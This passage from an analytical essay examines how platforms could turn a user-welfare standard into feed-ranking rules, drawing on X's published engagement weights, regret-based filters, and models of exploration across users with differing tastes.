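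Weighting can correct for differences that the platform can observe. If young people respond half as often as older people, the platform can count each young person's answer twice. Weighting won't fix the example above, because the response rate there depends on satisfaction, which the platform knows only for people who answer. An A/B test can still be informative if the same bias affects both groups, but not if the new feed changes who responds.

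Surveys miss some viewers. Kuaishou waits until someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video before asking them to rate it, so that people know what they are rating. Someone who dislikes a video and swipes away after two seconds is therefore never asked. Surveys also miss people who have given up on the app, which can make a worse feed look better. If 60 users would give the feed five stars and 40 would give it two, the average is 3.8. If half of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to 4.25, although nobody's opinion has improved.

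People may also give the answer they think they ought to give. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To discourage flattering answers, the researchers asked participants to design a feed for an invented person rather than themselves. The resulting feeds drew on more reliable sources than one that maximized engagement, and participants found them more satisfying.

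Asking people to choose for a stranger may replace one kind of respectable answer with another, because they could choose what they think strangers should read. Kim and colleagues found that participants considered what was appropriate for the invented person as well as what that person would enjoy. The study also deliberately excluded people whose stated and revealed preferences agreed, so it can't show how often the two differ.

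Users who give ratings that sound respectable could seriously distort a method that relies on them. With the weights used earlier, each point on an item's rating score adds 1.5 to Anwar and colleagues' estimate of its enrichment. If the user rates the article one point higher because reading long articles seems admirable, its estimated enrichment rises from 8 to 9.5. The method would then treat the user's failure to read the article as evidence of temptation, when it is partly evidence that they like the article less than they claim.

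There is some reason to think the Twitter audit didn't suffer badly from people answering to look good. Such people would probably have rejected attacks on their opponents as readily as attacks on their own side, but the feed built from users' answers removed the attacks on their own side and left about the same share of attacks on the other side.

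## Turning a welfare standard into a ranking rule

Whether a standard relies on choices or on survey answers, a platform has to build it into the software that orders the feed. X has published enough of its code to show how a feed's ranking score works.

### X's published formula

X describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write it as

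*S* = Σ *w*ₖ·*p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action *k*, such as liking the post, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that action. The probabilities are forecasts, but Li and Gao call the weights "a judgment made by the platform".

X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that release, the model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, each second of viewing 0.004, and a report −234. These weights multiply the chance that this particular user will act, not the number of people who already have, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the score.

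The table applies four of the August weights to invented evening predictions for the four-item user. The weight for tapping "not interested" was −43.2.

| Item | Like | Reply | Seconds viewed | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 32% | 1% | 40 | 0.2% | 0.28 |
| Outrage post | 10% | 6% | 25 | 0.5% | 0.23 |
| Friend's update | 30% | 0.5% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.17 |
| Article | 4% | 0.5% | 30 | 0.2% | 0.08 |

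Platforms change these weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted of the 2023 version. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the release from early December 2026, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, the fifth value for "not interested" since August. If we change only those two weights and keep the same predictions about the user, the friend's update rises to 0.22 and the outrage post falls to 0.19, so they swap places.

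Published code doesn't necessarily show what a platform runs. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the 2025 version of X's code and found 13 points where the working system depended on models, lists or settings that X had not released. For example, the code included the rule that marks down posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, but X could override the rule's published value of 0.75. The August release filled some of these gaps.

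### Where a standard can enter

A designer can apply a welfare standard to the label a model learns to predict, the weights or limits in the score, the test a change must pass before launch, or the set of feeds on offer. P∗, which ranks items only where a user's choices never conflict, is useful in all four places but can't produce a full ranking in any of them.

Changing the label changes what the model forecasts. In October 2026, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). A designer who wanted to use P∗ could train a model on pairs of items, adjusting its scores *s* until the better item in each pair comes out higher. A common way to do this is to minimize

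log(1 + e^(*s*(worse item) − *s*(better item))).

For the four-item user, P∗ supplies only the clip over the outrage post, so the article and the friend's update never enter the calculation.

But the trained model will still give them scores. If it learns from many such pairs that short videos beat angry text, it may also put the clip above the long article, even though the user's choices between those two conflict. A safer design trains one model for each setting and ranks a pair only when all the models agree.

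A designer can't use P∗ to work out how many seconds of viewing are worth one reply, but can use it to rule out some weights. With the other August weights fixed, the clip scores higher than the outrage post only if the weight on replies is below about 6. X's weight of 5 meets that condition, but the 2023 weight, which Li and Gao give as 13.5, does not, because the outrage post would score 0.74 and the clip 0.37. P∗ still permits any weight from 0 to just under about 6, and over that range the outrage post moves from last place to second.

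Limits work differently from weights, because in a weighted sum enough predicted likes can make up for any shortfall elsewhere. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated how posts about the 2024 American election would spread. Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of posts that linked to unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. A threshold that scaled down a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations worked much better, reducing the extra exposure without lowering engagement.

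That threshold would not help the four-item user, because the outrage post is the item most likely to get a reply. A rule described in X's code might help. Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply, and that under the rule, predicted replies to these posts earn no points. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is active, because one switch is missing from the public code. If the rule were active, a labeled outrage post would lose 0.30 points under the August weights and drop to last place.

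P∗ supports the narrower limit of holding back the outrage post whenever the clip is available. Once the user has watched the clip, it is no longer an alternative, and P∗ gives no reason to rank the outrage post below the article or the friend's update.

Before a launch, a platform could compare what each user picks in the old version and the new one. The change leaves a user unambiguously worse off if P∗ ranks the old pick above the new one. If an update removes clips from the evening feed and the user turns to the outrage post, the platform would have a reason under P∗ to block the launch. But it would never have a reason under P∗ to block a change of layout alone. The platform would also have to predict what each user would have picked in the version they didn't see.

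P∗ can also guide which feeds a platform offers. The platform could offer three feeds, each opening with one of the weak welfare optima (the article, the friend's update or the clip). P∗ gives no reason to add a fourth that opens with the outrage post, though Sugden's criterion would support adding it. P∗ doesn't help the platform decide which of the three feeds should be the default.

### Breaking the ties

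P∗ leaves 12 possible orders of the four items, so the designer needs a second rule to pick one. A simple method is to fill the places from the top, each time using the second rule to choose among the items that no remaining item unambiguously beats. For the newest-first row, suppose again that the article appeared first, then the friend's update, the clip and the outrage post.

| Second rule | Resulting order |
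|---|---|
| August engagement score | Clip, outrage post, friend's update, article |
| Newest first | Clip, outrage post, friend's update, article |
| Choices from the morning list | Friend's update, article, clip, outrage post |
| Choices made a day ahead | Article, friend's update, clip, outrage post |

The engagement score restores exactly the order a designer would have had without P∗. The outrage post is ineligible for first place while the clip remains, and the clip outscores the other two items, so the clip ranks first. The outrage post then becomes eligible and takes second place because it has the highest remaining score. The clip would still rank first if the outrage post were removed altogether.

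The same thing would happen on most feeds where engagement breaks the ties. The standard would change the ranking only where engagement contradicts a unanimous choice, as it would with a reply weight of 13.5. Everywhere else, the feed would optimize engagement, even if the company described it as following a welfare standard.

A rule that ignores engagement isn't necessarily neutral either. Newest-first ordering gives the same result in this example because the outrage post was the newest item and P∗ requires the clip to precede it. Drawing one of the 12 permitted orders at random also favors the clip, which comes first in six of them, while the article and the friend's update each come first in three. If the platform instead draws the first item at random from the three optima, each has an equal chance.

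A designer can defend one of these rules, but only with a reason that P∗ doesn't provide. For instance, following the choices a user makes a day ahead amounts to adopting the long-run criterion for every pair on which the user's choices conflict.

### A filter based on regret

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* tests a similar arrangement, in which a welfare standard excludes some options and a conventional score ranks the rest. It studies leisure trips, where bad advice wastes the user's travel time and money. The value of a trip is the benefit of the activity minus the time and money spent getting there.

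The researchers compare two filters. One allows a recommendation only if the trip is likely enough to be worth taking at all. The other uses regret, defined as

regret = value of the best available option − value of the recommended option,

and allows a recommendation only if its expected regret is below a limit. The usual score, based on factors such as popularity and proximity, then picks from whatever passes. If nothing passes, the system makes no recommendation and people choose for themselves.

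The test was a simulation of 250 people in an invented city. Each day after work, they chose a kind of activity, such as live music or a museum, and received a suggestion that they could accept or ignore. Some compared every option, while others repeated old habits or took the first acceptable place. The system learned from their feedback for 59 days, and the results are from day 60, averaged over five runs. Simulating the same people without a recommender showed who the advice had made worse off.

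| Recommender | Average value of a trip | Trips not worth taking | People worse off than without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| At least a 30% chance that the trip is worthwhile | 0.214 | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| Regret limit | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender helped 43.8 percent of people and harmed nearly as many. The regret limit reduced the share harmed by about a fifth and closed about half the gap in average value between the standard system and one with perfect knowledge. The paper reports higher figures, roughly 30 percent and two-thirds, but they don't match its own tables. People who were still harmed under the regret limit lost 9 percent less on average.

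The most successful regret limit was a mild veto, set at the 95th percentile of expected regret under the standard system, so it mainly excluded the worst suggestions. Stricter limits removed too many useful suggestions and left people to their own choices, which were worse on average. Even the recommender with access to everyone's tastes harmed more than a quarter of people, partly because it did not account for congestion or for what they would have done without it.

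This is encouraging for designers who want to add a veto to an existing score. But the simulation gives each person, even one who chooses by habit, a single set of true values, and it calculates regret as a difference between those values. P∗ has no such quantities. To use a regret limit on the four-item feed, a designer would first need something like Anwar and colleagues' enrichment scores, which were 8 for the article, 6 for the friend's update, 3 for the clip and 0 for the outrage post.

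The clip's regret is then 8 − 3 = 5. With a limit of 4, only the article and the friend's update pass, and the August engagement score puts the update first. With a limit of 6, the clip also passes and ranks first again. The researchers had a measure of welfare in the simulated city for finding the best limit, but a real platform would have to derive that measure from its chosen standard.

### Conflicts between users

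The average value of a trip combines gains and losses across many people, so some people's gains can offset other people's losses. The same problem arises whenever a platform judges a change by an A/B test, but it doesn't arise with one inconsistent user.

Suppose Ana always chooses clips and Ben always chooses articles. Neither has made conflicting choices, so there is no reason to look for a mistake or exclude any of their choices. A personalized feed can give both of them what they choose. Their interests conflict only over decisions that apply to everyone, such as the weights in the score, the default feed or whether to launch a new version.

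When a person's evening choices conflict with the choices they made a day ahead, the same person bears the loss and enjoys the gain. But if a new version helps Ana and harms Ben, Ana's gain doesn't make up for Ben's loss unless somebody compensates him.

A platform could refuse any change that leaves one user unambiguously worse off, but this would block almost every change. If a change harmed one user in 100,000, a platform with ten million users would have to abandon it because it harmed 100 people. Comparing the number of users who gain with the number who lose avoids this problem, but it treats a trivial gain as equal to a serious loss.

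Adding up utilities takes the size of gains and losses into account, but it requires a common unit, which choices don't supply. If we double every number in Ana's utility function, it predicts the same choices, yet she counts twice as much in the total. Minutes of viewing can be added across people, but the total gives someone who watches for three hours a day 18 times as much influence as someone who watches for ten minutes.

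*Recommender Ecosystems*, by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, shows how matching every user with their favorite creator can leave some users worse off. In its example, eight users each want one recommendation, and two creators supply the content. Five users prefer one creator and three prefer the other. A creator with fewer than four users leaves. If the platform matches everyone with their favorite, the less popular creator leaves and three users lose the content they prefer. If the platform instead sends that creator one of the other five users, who is almost indifferent between the two, both creators stay.

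If the one user loses 0.1 each time and the three others each gain 1, the total rises by 2.9. But the user who loses may always choose the more popular creator, in which case P∗ ranks the new recommendation below the old one. Boutilier and colleagues note that the second arrangement is best only for certain objectives. Maximizing total utility favors it, while a rule against making anyone worse off would keep whichever arrangement the platform started with.

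### What engagement misses when users are consistent

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that measures whether people engage but not how much they benefit. Users in the model have no self-control problems. Each picks the most valuable option available, with some random variation in how appealing each item is.

The platform shows two items in each round, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone. A small fraction *p* of users are enthusiasts for niche items and value them at (1 − *p*)/*p*, while everyone else values them at −1. The average value of niche items is therefore zero. Taking neither item is also worth zero on average. If the two items have base values *V*₁ and *V*₂, then

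chance of engagement = (e^*V*₁ + e^*V*₂)/(1 + e^*V*₁ + e^*V*₂)

expected utility = ln(1 + e^*V*₁ + e^*V*₂).

Suppose one user in 1,000 is an enthusiast, so that a niche item is worth 999 to that person.

| Items shown | User | Chance of engagement | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | Anyone | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | Most users | 75.5% | 1.41 |
| One popular, one niche | Enthusiast | Almost 100% | 999 |

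Showing a niche item lowers engagement among 999 users and can raise the enthusiast's engagement by only about 15 percentage points. Besbes and colleagues prove that when enthusiasts are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement never shows niche items and so never learns who would love them.

The alternative policy starts with one item of each kind and updates its estimate that the user is an enthusiast after every choice. Once that estimate falls below its starting value, the platform shows only popular items. When very few users are enthusiasts, the platform switches about 91 percent of the others back to popular items after one round. If the platform gives the next round 99.9 percent as much weight as the current one, this policy loses 0.011 percent of engagement and raises total utility by 53.7 percent. If the platform gives future rounds no weight, the policy loses 10.6 percent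 of engagement and raises utility by 29.3 percent.

Besbes and colleagues also simulated a simpler policy for a platform that doesn't know how values vary. The platform shows a mixture for a fixed number of rounds, then shows only the type the user picked more often. When relatively few users valued niche items highly, this policy also produced much more utility for a small loss of engagement, provided that the platform gave enough weight to later rounds.

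These results depend heavily on adding up utility across users. In the example with 1,000 people, 999 lose 0.45 in each round of exploration, and the whole gain goes to one person. A vote held after everyone knew their own tastes would go 999 to 1 against the policy. P∗ could not be used to weigh the one large gain against the many small losses, because it shows which option is better for a person but not by how much.

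A good reply to this objection is that nobody knows who the enthusiast is before the platform explores, so each user faces a small loss and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a very large gain. Many users would accept that gamble, which makes the policy easier to justify than one that knowingly takes from some users to benefit others.

But the gamble is attractive only if the rare gain is that large, and the platform can't learn this from clicks. An enthusiast who values the niche item at 10 engages more than 99.99 percent of the time, so their clicks look almost the same as those of someone who values it at 999. If the true value were 10, one enthusiast would gain about 8 per round, while the other 999 users would together lose about 450 in the first round alone. The policy would take more than 50 rounds to break even.
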